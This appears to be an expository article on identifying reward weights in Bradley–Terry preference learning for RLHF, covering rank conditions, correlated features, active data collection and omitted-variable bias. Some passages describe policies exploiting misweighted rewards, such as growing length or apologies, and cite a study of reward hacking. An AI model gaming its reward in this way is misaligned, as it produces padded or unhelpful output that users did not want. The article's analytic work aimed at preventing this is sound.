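# Active data collection for identifying reward weights in preference learning

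## Preference comparisons, features and reward weights

Developers of AI assistants adjust large language models to human preferences by asking people to compare responses. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Active data collection means deliberately choosing which comparisons annotators see, by selecting from existing ones, rewriting responses or changing prompts. One reason to do this is to learn how much people value each property of a response, which is often unclear from ordinary comparisons because the properties rise and fall together.

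A person's choice between two responses may not show which feature they preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of responses from 21 language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so Flan-T5-XXL's answer was wrong, but it was also very short and included no advice. Correctness, length and the caveat could each explain the choice, and more comparisons with the same three differences would not show which one mattered.

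### The Bradley–Terry model

A feature is a measurable property of a prompt and response, such as the number of words. Write φ(x, y) for the list of feature values of response y to prompt x. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …,

where the reward weights w say how much one more unit of each feature adds. When an annotator compares y with y′, what counts is the feature difference δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), since the two rewards differ by w·δ.

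People do not always pick the response with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the reward difference into a probability: the annotator prefers the first response with probability

p = σ(w·δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of zero gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Statisticians have long used the Bradley-Terry model to rank sports teams. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask what justifies applying it to annotators' preferences. A team plays many matches, so its score can be estimated individually. The same is true of language models on public voting sites, one of which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. But a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is far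 too few to estimate its score individually. The solution goes back to Springall (1973), who modeled each competitor's score as a weighted sum of its measured features. Fitting the model is then logistic regression on feature differences, and each comparison provides information about every other response with the same features.

In their derivation, Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed reward, that each annotator perceives it with some personal deviation, and that the difference between the deviations for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the same for all prompts. (A Gaussian distribution would give Thurstone's older model instead.) The weights can therefore be measured only relative to the noise, so if annotators became twice as consistent, all the weights would appear to double. Anything that adds equally to both responses' rewards also cancels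 out, so the topic of a prompt, for instance, can receive no weight by itself, however strongly annotators feel about it. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only those directions of w that change reward differences. A weight is identifiable here when the answer probabilities determine it uniquely, so that unlimited answers to the same kinds of comparison would reveal it.

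Reward models in practice rarely have a short list of named features. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. The new layer often computes a weighted sum too, but of the network's internal representation, which has 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. These coordinates have no names, and training commonly changes them along with the weights. A "weight on length" is therefore a simplification, and sometimes a poor one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. No single linear weight describes that, though an extra feature combining conciseness with the type of task could come closer. The simplification is still useful because it lets us state exactly what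 a set of comparisons can and cannot reveal.

### Supporting detail and length

Take two features: supporting detail, the number of distinct facts, examples or reasons that back up an answer, and length, in hundreds of words. Suppose that annotators' true weights are 0.6 for each supporting point and −0.2 for each hundred words. They like substance and mildly dislike reading. (The numbers are invented.) Response A makes five supporting points in 300 words, and response B makes two in 150. The feature difference is δ = (3, 1.5), so

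w·δ = 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

Annotators choose A about 82% of the time.

Now suppose that every ordinary pair of responses has this shape, with 50 more words for each further supporting point. Someone who believed that annotators care about detail at 0.5 a point and are indifferent to length would also predict 82%. So would someone who believed that they ignore detail altogether and like length at 1 per hundred words. In fact any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 make the same prediction for every pair of this shape, and a million more labels would not choose among them. A pair of another shape would. Imagine a response set against a padded copy of itself, 300 words longer with no new supporting point:

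| Weights (detail, length) | A preferred to B, δ = (3, 1.5) | Padded preferred to plain, δ = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.2 (true) | 82% | 35% |
| 0.5, 0 | 82% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 82% | 95% |

The proportion is not this exact in real responses. The looser it is, the more information the labels provide about each weight separately. In general, whether all the weights can be recovered depends on how many independent directions the feature differences span.

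There is decent evidence that more detailed responses also tend to be longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, estimated the amount of information in GPT-4's responses and found that it rose with word count. They also asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, then used GPT-4 to judge them. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. This ranking doesn't show whether length or detail made the difference, because the instruction to be detailed increased both. In another test, they repeated the same answer three times, which added words but no information, and the result won less than half the time against an ordinary answer. This hints that GPT-4 was not rewarding length, although it may well penalize repetition, and its preferences may not match people's.

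The best recent evidence from people comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 PRISM responses that 1,396 participants had rated from 1 to 100. The researchers compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote them. Of the twelve features they examined, length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Length may have stood in for a kind of detail that the researchers didn't measure, so this result does not establish that people prefer long answers for their length. The same participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but the researchers' text measure of information, a count of numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, had almost no association with that perception once length was in the regression.

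Annotators' explanations don't reliably separate length from detail either. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which annotators justify their choices in a sentence or two, 31% of justifications contain a word from the list for verbosity. That list includes "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "long" and "verbose".

### Why predicting choices is not enough

If the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, all three rows of the table score equally well on them. That is enough for predicting such choices, but developers also optimise a language model against the reward, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Liu and colleagues derive the exact solution, in which the new model's probability for each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ =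 1 and weights of 0 on detail and 1 on length, optimisation multiplies the odds of the padded response relative to the plain one by e³, about 20. The true weights would have multiplied them by e^(−0.6), about 0.55. A kind of response that was rare in the sample, and that no annotator judged, therefore becomes common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that harder optimisation may lead the model to produce more responses unlike those that annotators labelled.

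Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how accurately reward models judge unfamiliar combinations of features. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then built training sets in which the differences in the two scores had correlations from 0 to 0.9, and trained reward models on the text without the scores. As the correlation increased, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. These pairs were harder even without any correlation in training, so only the further drop of nearly seven points is due to correlation. High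 correlations also occur outside these constructed training sets, since the correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, shows the effect of optimising a badly weighted reward. It trained a model against a hand-built reward for surface features, including length. Responses grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the generation limit. Over the second half of training, the hand-built reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. Because annotators played no part in the hand-built reward, the experiment offers no evidence about how wrong weights arise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead describes a trained reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

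An increase in response length does not prove that a weight is wrong, though. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses nearly tripled in length during training, and longer responses tended to satisfy more rubric items. They also contained more claims, each with some risk of being false.

The weight on length has to be estimated from comparisons that provide evidence about it, rather than simply set to zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues in which two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some newer reward models already err against length, penalising verbosity on mathematics questions even when the answer is equally correct.

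### Three ways to obtain comparisons

The easiest way to collect preference data is to record it during ordinary use. Users write prompts, a model gives its ordinary responses, and the developer records which one the user prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe much preference data as "collected opportunistically" in this way. A passive sample like this has the advantage of reflecting real use, but the model's usual way of responding determines the feature differences. If the model adds 50 words whenever it adds a point, nearly every comparison is uninformative in the same way as A against B. The people who write the prompts also judge the answers, so medical experts, for example, may both ask questions that draw out technical answers and like such answers more than other users would.

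An experimenter can instead select pairs from a pool. Generating responses costs little compared with paying annotators, so there are usually far more candidate pairs than the budget for labels can cover. The experimenter sends annotators the pairs expected to provide the most information about the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these are pairs with a large feature difference and an answer that is hard to predict. Robotics researchers work in a similar way, often with explicit weights on named features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot chooses two trajectories to show a person so that the person's answer should be as informative as possible about the weights. In the running example, selection could find the rare 450-word response with only two supporting points, provided the pool contains one.

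The remaining way is to construct the comparison by intervention, a deliberate change to a prompt, to a response, or to who sees which. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in a single factor. Here an editor could restate the sentences of response B until it runs to 450 words, without adding a supporting point. Comparing the padded version with the original gives δ = (0, 3), the comparison missing from the passive sample. A hundred independent judgments would estimate the share of annotators who prefer the padded version with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is usually enough to tell 35% from 50% and from 95%. An experimenter can also construct many such pairs and then select among them. This approach depends on the edit changing length and nothing else that annotators care about. Hu and colleagues' answer pasted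 three times over was longer and no more informative, but it was also plainly repetitive.

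## When comparisons determine the weights

In the example of supporting detail and length, a single padded response could distinguish weightings that a million ordinary labels could not. A short linear algebra argument gives the general condition under which comparisons determine the weights.

### The rank condition

If the features are known and the noise in annotators' answers has a fixed scale, the weights w are identifiable exactly when the observed feature differences span the feature space. This means that every possible difference is a weighted sum of observed ones. With k features, the data must include k comparisons whose differences are linearly independent, or equivalently, the matrix with one row δ per comparison must have rank k.

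Because the logistic function is one-to-one, two candidate weightings w and w′ predict the same answer probabilities for a comparison exactly when w·δ = w′·δ. They therefore agree on the whole dataset exactly when w − w′ is orthogonal to every observed δ. If the observed differences span the space, w − w′ must also be orthogonal to itself, so it is zero and the two weightings are the same. If they do not span the space, some nonzero vector v is orthogonal to all of them, and w + cv predicts the same probabilities as w for every number c.

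If length is measured in units of 50 words, the ordinary pairs, in which each extra supporting point adds 50 words, all have δ proportional to (1, 1). For simple arithmetic, we assume this time that the true weights are 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on length. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7) all give a reward difference of 1 when δ = (1, 1), so they all predict that 73.1% of annotators will prefer the first response. An editor then adds one supporting point to a response and trims the wording elsewhere to keep the length the same. The edited pair has δ = (1, 0), for which the three weightings predict 73.1%, 50% and 57.4% respectively.

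If annotators prefer the edited response 57.4% of the time, inverting the logistic function recovers both weights:

w₁ + w₂ = log(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1 and w₁ = log(0.574/0.426) ≈ 0.3, so w₂ ≈ 0.7.

The differences only need to have full rank, so they can be correlated. Suppose that 99% of comparisons have δ = (1, 1) and 1% have δ = (1, 0), with a coin toss deciding which response comes first. The correlation between the two feature differences is 0.995, yet unlimited answers would give both weights exactly. With a limited number of answers, the correlation makes the estimates much less precise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise describe the loss of accuracy in their UltraFeedback experiment as a statistical problem and say the weights remained identifiable in principle.

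They also consider perfect correlation unrealistic in practice. That seems right for two features measured separately, but the rank condition can fail for other reasons. A list of features might include the word counts of the introduction and the body as well as their total, or there may be too few comparisons. If the features are the 12,288 coordinates of GPT-3's internal representation, fewer than 12,288 comparisons cannot identify the weights, whatever the responses look like.

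Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a more general version of the condition that allows for known constraints on the weights. (BTL stands for Bradley–Terry–Luce, another name for the same model.) One of their examples has four alternatives with features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Ignoring signs, the feature differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are linearly independent, so both weights are identifiable. The reward difference between the first and third alternatives is therefore identifiable, although nobody compared them.

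This would be impossible if each alternative had a separate score unrelated to its features. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that if no item in one group is ever compared with an item in another, no amount of data can rank items across the two groups. In preference datasets, where most responses appear only once, the shared weights connect the comparisons.

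When the differences don't span the space, the answers still identify part of w, its projection onto the directions they do span. Li and Xu show that setting the remaining part to zero gives a unique set of weights with the same predicted answers. For the ordinary pairs alone, this gives (0.5, 0.5), whether the true weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.3, 0.7). A ridge penalty, which is often added to keep fitted weights small, splits the reward difference between the features in the same proportions. But those proportions depend on the units. If length is measured in single words, the ordinary pairs have δ proportional to (1, 50), and the same rule attributes 99.96% of the reward difference to length. Getting one definite set of weights from software is therefore not evidence that the comparisons determined them.

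### What unlimited answers leave open

The topic of a prompt cancels out of every comparison, so its coordinate of δ is always zero and no choice of responses can make the differences span it. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the same goes for any function of the prompt added to the reward. A reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is thus no evidence that the first response is better. The ambiguity does no harm in the exact solution for optimising a language model. The extra term multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which drops out because the probabilities must sum to one. (An interaction between the topic and a response feature does not cancel, and changing the prompts can help to identify it.)

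The answers also don't determine the overall scale of the weights, since they measure the weights only relative to the noise. Weights of (0.6, 1.4) with twice the noise give exactly the same probabilities as (0.3, 0.7), and Li and Xu note that the same holds for any positive multiple. The ratio between the weights doesn't change, so one more supporting point is still worth about as much to annotators as 21 more words. Doubling the reward has the same effect on optimisation as halving the penalty strength τ, so a developer who tunes τ by trial and error doesn't need to know the scale.

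The rank condition depends on noise in the annotators' choices. Annotators without noise would always choose the response with the higher reward, so an experimenter could learn only the sign of w·δ from each answer. In the example, the 73.1% and 57.4% would both become 100%. The experimenter could conclude only that w₁ + w₂ and w₁ are positive, which leaves 135 of the 360 degrees of possible directions for w. That range includes (1, −0.9), under which annotators dislike length. More pairs would narrow the range, and the most useful ones would be nearly tied. A pair with δ = (7, −3) is an exact tie under the true weights, so pairs slightly to either side of it would closely determine the direction of w, but they would give no information about its magnitude.

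Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result about a different kind of uncertainty. In their setting, a person makes repeated yes-or-no decisions without knowing for certain which answer is correct. For example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. A needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. If q is the probability of a heart attack given the patient's records, the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c. Someone who knows q for every patient can estimate c by finding the value of q at which the doctor starts to treat.

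The number of decisions needed to estimate c depends on how often borderline cases arise. Let d be roughly the density of cases with q near c. Laidlaw and Russell show that log(2/α)/(dε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − α, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c is not too close to either end, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes about 740.

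If every case is clear-cut, so that q is always 0 or 1, every value of c leads to the same decisions. The paper proves that, for any ε below 1/4, any estimation method will then be off by at least ε with probability at least 1/2 for some value of c, no matter how many decisions it uses.

The doctor follows the rule exactly and the uncertainty is about the patient, so the theorem does not show that inconsistent annotators are preferable. Treating a patient adds 1 − q expected needless treatments and removes q expected missed heart attacks, so δ = (1 − q, −q), with weights −c and −(1 − c). The clear-cut cases, q = 0 and q = 1, have differences (1, 0) and (0, −1), which span the plane and so satisfy the rank condition. Noisy Bradley–Terry answers to those two cases would identify c, whereas perfectly consistent decisions do not.

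### Identifiable weights without a finite estimate

Even if unlimited answers would identify the weights, the usual estimate may not exist when the number of answers is limited. This estimate, called maximum likelihood, is the set of weights that makes the recorded answers most probable. If five annotators judge the pair with δ = (1, 1) and all prefer the first response, then increasing w₁ + w₂ always makes their answers more probable, so no finite weights maximize that probability. With true weights of (0.3, 0.7) and five independent answers to each of the two pairs, there is a 27% chance that at least one pair gets unanimous answers. With twenty answers to each, the chance falls to 0.2%.

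Statisticians call answers separable when some nonzero weighting gives the chosen response at least as high a reward as the rejected one in every comparison, and a higher reward in at least one. Li and Xu stress that a positive definite information matrix doesn't rule out separable answers. The matrix depends on the comparisons and the answer probabilities, not on the answers annotators gave.

Ranking models that give each item its own score have the same problem, since an undefeated item gets an infinite score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the exact condition for a finite estimate to Ford (1957). However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat one in the other. This can be checked only after the comparisons are made. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that can be checked beforehand, given a guess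 at the scores. For m items, it requires the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the information matrix to be at least 2 log(m). Ford's condition then fails with probability at most 2/√m, which is 20% for 100 items and 2% for 10,000.

Separable answers are common in reward models with thousands of coordinates. If the differences are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more comparisons than coordinates, some weighting fits every answer perfectly. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite. But Li and Xu warn that if the answers remain separable, how far the estimate goes in the unbounded direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

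### When each response has its own intercept

So far the measured features have accounted for the entire reward. Responses also differ in ways that nobody has measured, and one way to allow for this is to give each item i an intercept βᵢ, a score of its own in addition to the weighted features. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studies a model in which item i beats item j with probability

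σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·z),

where z lists the covariates, or measured features, of that particular comparison, and γ contains their weights. The original motivation was home advantage in sport, for which z is 1 if team i is at home and −1 if it is away.

Adding a constant to every intercept doesn't change the model's predictions, so Yan fixes one intercept at zero. The remaining parameters are identifiable if a matrix has full column rank, where the matrix has one row for each comparison and one column for each covariate and remaining intercept. This requires that differences between intercepts cannot reproduce any combination of the covariates.

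The condition fails for fixed attributes of the items, where z = xᵢ − xⱼ. One can subtract any vector c from γ and add c·xᵢ to each intercept without changing a single prediction:

(βᵢ + c·xᵢ) − (βⱼ + c·xⱼ) + (γ − c)·(xᵢ − xⱼ) = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The length of a response is a fixed attribute, so once every response has an unrestricted intercept, no number of comparisons among those responses can identify the weight on length. Fang and colleagues recommend covariates that vary from one comparison to the next, such as home advantage or an item's position in a list of search results. For fixed attributes, the model needs further constraints.

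Li and Xu describe one such constraint, which requires the intercepts to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with the attributes. Under this constraint, the weights are identifiable if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. The constraint is convenient for ranking but unsuitable for learning what annotators value. It attributes to length everything that length can linearly explain, including the effect of any unmeasured good quality that longer responses tend to have.

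Li and Xu's general condition covers models with and without intercepts. It uses a matrix with a row for each item. The matrix has one column for each group of items that comparisons connect, with a 1 for each item in the group and a 0 for every other item. The remaining columns contain the features, with one column for each parameter that the constraints leave free. The parameters are identifiable exactly when all the columns are linearly independent, because a combination of features that is constant within each group makes no difference to any comparison that took place. In the example of four alternatives, there are two groups and two features, and the matrix has the required rank of four.

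When there are more candidate features than comparisons, the ordinary rank condition must fail. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can still be identifiable if most of the weights are zero. If at most m covariates matter, but nobody knows which, the intercepts and weights are identifiable exactly when the joint rank condition holds for every set of up to 2m covariates. The condition needs 2m because two rival explanations may use two entirely different sets of m covariates. This result could help an experimenter with a long list of candidate features, but only if annotators ignore nearly all of them, and fixed attributes remain as much of a problem as before.

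Editing responses is a more direct solution. Suppose padding a response changes its length and nothing else that annotators care about. The original and the padded copy can then share an intercept, which cancels when annotators compare them, leaving only the weight on length to estimate.

### Five causal assumptions

The rank condition assumes a linear reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not, and they set out five assumptions for predicting how annotators would answer any comparison, including unseen ones. They view a comparison as a treatment, in the medical sense, that the data collection assigns to an annotator.

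The first is consistency, which means that the recorded answer is the one the annotator would give to the recorded comparison. This would fail if, say, the interface cut off the end of a long response but the dataset contained the full text.

Unconfoundedness means that how annotators would answer is independent of which comparison they receive. This fails when medical experts both write technical prompts and prefer technical answers. If the experimenter knows who the experts are, independence only needs to hold separately among experts and among non-experts.

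Positivity requires every combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. Under these three assumptions, the share of annotators who prefer a response in the observed comparisons equals the share who would prefer it if every annotator judged that comparison. But positivity can't be met in practice for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words, and almost none of them will ever be in a dataset.

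Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add latent sufficiency, the assumption that the text affects the reward only through a limited set of features. Some features describe the prompt, such as the type of task, and others describe the response in the context of the prompt, such as its factual correctness. If the set omits a feature that affects the reward, the estimated effects of correlated features will include some of its effect.

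If latent sufficiency holds, latent positivity can replace positivity. Latent positivity requires that every combination of the prompt's features and the two responses' features have some chance of appearing, even if some particular texts have none. An experimenter can then predict the answer to a new comparison by averaging the answers to earlier comparisons with the same features.

Latent positivity is much stronger than the rank condition. With ten yes-or-no features of responses, latent positivity requires all 4¹⁰ combinations for an ordered pair of responses, which is over a million even before counting the features of prompts. The linear model needs only ten linearly independent differences. Latent positivity guarantees these because, for each feature, the combinations include pairs that differ in that feature alone. But the rank condition can hold without latent positivity. For example,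 with two features, pairs with differences (1, 1) and (1, 0) satisfy the rank condition even though the second feature, length, never varies alone.

Part of the reduction in unknowns comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single reward and that only the difference between rewards matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that preferences fit this model exactly when the odds of preferring y to y′ are a ratio h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. Circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, violate this condition. With ten yes-or-no features, the model reduces the million combinations to 1,023 unknown rewards, measured relative to a response with none of the features. Linearity, the assumption that each feature adds the same amount to the reward whatever the other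 features are, then reduces the 1,023 unknowns to ten.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient rather than necessary, so it is legitimate to assume linearity instead of latent positivity. But the comparisons that identify the weights may not be able to test linearity. Suppose that detail and length are each either present or absent, and that annotators value length only when it comes with detail. The reward is 0.3 for detail alone, 1 for both, and 0 for length alone or neither. Annotators compare a bare response, with neither feature, against one with both and against one with only detail. As before, 73.1% prefer the response with both features to the bare one, and 57.4% prefer the response with only detail. The linear model returns weights of (0.3, 0.7) and predicts that 66.8% of annotators would prefer a long response without detail to the bare one.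 They would actually split evenly, and collecting more answers to the original two comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

A comparison between the long response without detail and the bare one would reveal it, even though the rank condition doesn't require that comparison. But adding the comparison to the data and refitting the linear model is not enough. If each of the three comparisons gets a third of an unlimited supply of labels, the fitted weights become about (0.52, 0.22). Pukdee and colleagues explain that when the model is wrong, fitting finds the closest approximation to the true preferences, giving more influence to comparisons that appear more often. A passive sample and a designed one can therefore yield different weights from the same annotators, however many labels each contains. To find the cause, an experimenter has to check the fit for each kind of comparison separately.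 Here the model predicts that 55% of annotators will prefer the long response without detail, but they split evenly. It predicts that 68% will prefer the response with both features, but 73% do.

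## What correlated features do to the estimates

With unlimited answers, we could recover both weights even if 99% of comparisons had δ = (1, 1) and only 1% had δ = (1, 0). But in a sample of 10,000 answers, only about 100 would be for (1, 0) pairs, the only ones that separate the two features. If the true weight on the first feature is 0.3, its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, which is too large to rule out zero. Correlation also makes estimates less precise in more realistic data, and a short calculation shows by how much for two features.

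### Variance inflation

The information matrix is the sum of p(1 − p)δδᵀ over all comparisons. Its inverse approximates the variance of the maximum likelihood estimates. Suppose that the differences in two features average zero and have correlation ρ, and that we scale each to have a variance of 1. If annotators are close to evenly split on most pairs, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so n comparisons give a matrix with n/4 on the diagonal and nρ/4 off it. Inverting it gives

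Var(ŵ₁) ≈ (n/4) / [(n/4)² − (nρ/4)²] = 4 / (n(1 − ρ²)).

| Correlation ρ | Variance relative to ρ = 0 | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.63 | 1.66 | 660 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20,100 |

Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback. When both features are known, overcoming a correlation of that size takes fairly little extra data. The amount needed becomes substantial only when the correlation exceeds about 0.9.

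Correlation between the features makes the estimate of w₁ + w₂ more precise and the estimate of w₁ − w₂ less precise. With 1,000 labels, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the standard error of the sum from 0.089 to 0.065 and increases that of the difference from 0.089 to 0.28. The errors in the two weights therefore tend to have opposite signs, so a sample that overstates the weight on detail usually understates the weight on length.

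With more than two features, ρ² becomes R², the share of the variance in one feature's differences that the other features together can predict. R² can be high even if no two features are strongly correlated, so a table of pairwise correlations may not reveal a high R². Suppose a response has ten sections whose lengths vary independently, and their sum explains 99% of the variance in an eleventh feature, such as reading time. The eleventh feature has a correlation of only 0.31 with each section's length, but the variance of its estimated weight is 100 times what it would be without them.

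### Pairs in which the features disagree

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the problem geometrically, assuming that annotators answer without noise. Each comparison is a point (δ₁, δ₂). If both weights are positive, the line w·δ = 0 slopes downwards through the origin and separates the comparisons won by the first response from those won by the second. When the first response is better on both features, the point lies on the same side of every such line, so any positive weights predict the right winner. Only discordant pairs, in which the two features favour different responses, can show how annotators weigh one feature against the other.

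If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of discordant pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

We can treat the two differences as projections of a random point, equally likely to lie in any direction, onto two fixed directions. If the projections have correlation ρ, the angle between those directions is arccos(ρ). The projections have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges of that angle, which together cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. This share is 50% at ρ = 0, 28% at 0.63, 14% at 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99.

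This explains how a badly weighted reward can do well on ordinary test data. Suppose the true weights are ¼ and ¾, but a model gives the two features equal weight. By the same argument about angles, it picks the wrong winner in 15% of pairs when ρ = 0 but in only 3.6% when ρ = 0.9. The overall error rate drops mainly because the test set contains fewer discordant pairs, since the model's error rate on those pairs falls only from 30% to 25%.

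Only discordant pairs matter if labels are noiseless. Real labels are noisy, so the experimenter can also learn from how often annotators choose the better response in concordant pairs. Under the assumptions behind the table, discordant pairs supply 28% of the information about w₁ − w₂ at ρ = 0.9. The rest comes from pairs in which one response is better on both features but by different amounts.

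### The UltraFeedback experiment

In their UltraFeedback experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from known weights of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on instruction-following. The response with the higher reward always won, with ties broken at random. Each of the four training sets had 15,000 pairs, which the researchers chose according to their score differences to set the correlation. The learner received an embedding of each prompt and response instead of the scores. The language model Llama-3-8B computed each embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a small neural network turned it into a reward.

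They tested each model on 15,000 new pairs with the same correlation as its training set (in distribution) and on 15,000 discordant pairs (out of distribution). The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in distribution | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy out of distribution | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

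As the geometry suggests, the problem is barely visible in the first row but plain in the second. The variance formula doesn't explain the size of the drop, however. If the model had received the two scores directly and the labels had ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, 15,000 labels would have been enough to estimate each weight with a standard error below 0.04, even at ρ = 0.9. The formula also doesn't explain why most of the drop came at lower correlations. Accuracy on discordant pairs fell by 4.8 points as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, where the variance rises by only 56%. It fell by another 1.9 points from 0.6 to 0.9, where the variance more than triples.

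The more likely explanation is that the model had to find the two features in the text as well as weigh them. When truthful responses usually also follow instructions, a rough measure of general quality predicts most labels, so training does little to make the network separate the two features. If this explanation is right, the two-feature formula understates the harm that moderate correlation does to real reward models. The experiment can't settle this, because selecting pairs by their scores may also have changed other properties of the text. It also used no human judgements, so it shows how correlation affects a learner when the true reward is known, but not how people weigh truthfulness.

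### Errors that more data does not remove

So far the model has included every feature that matters. If annotators also care about length but the experimenter fits a model with detail alone, the estimated weight on detail is biased, because it includes the part of length's effect that detail predicts. In linear regression with standardised features, the estimate converges to w₁ + ρw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the true weights on detail and length and ρ is the correlation between them. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) separates omitted-variable bias into two factors, the outcome variation that the omitted variable explains and the association between the omitted and included variables, and finds the association more central.

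Logistic regression has a further complication. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) studies the bias that remains in a logistic model even when randomisation has made the omitted variable independent of the treatment. The paper approximates the logistic function by a normal curve. Applied to two normally distributed feature differences, the same approximation says that the estimated weight on detail tends to

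(w₁ + ρw₂) / √(1 + (π/8)w₂²(1 − ρ²)).

Suppose the true weights are 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on length, and the two features have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. A model that omits length would then estimate the weight on detail at around 0.91 instead of 0.3. Increasing the number of labels from a thousand to a hundred thousand would reduce the standard error from about 0.08 to about 0.008, but the estimate would still center around 0.91. Including length in the model would correct this bias but make the estimate less precise.

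At ρ = 0 the formula gives 0.27, so the numerator's bias is gone but a slight shrinkage remains. According to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), Neuhaus showed in 1998 that, for small treatment effects, this shrinkage grows with the omitted variable's variance and weight and disappears if either is zero. It is fairly harmless for preference data, because an omitted feature that is unrelated to all the others acts like extra noise in the answers and shrinks every weight by about the same factor, leaving their ratios nearly unchanged.

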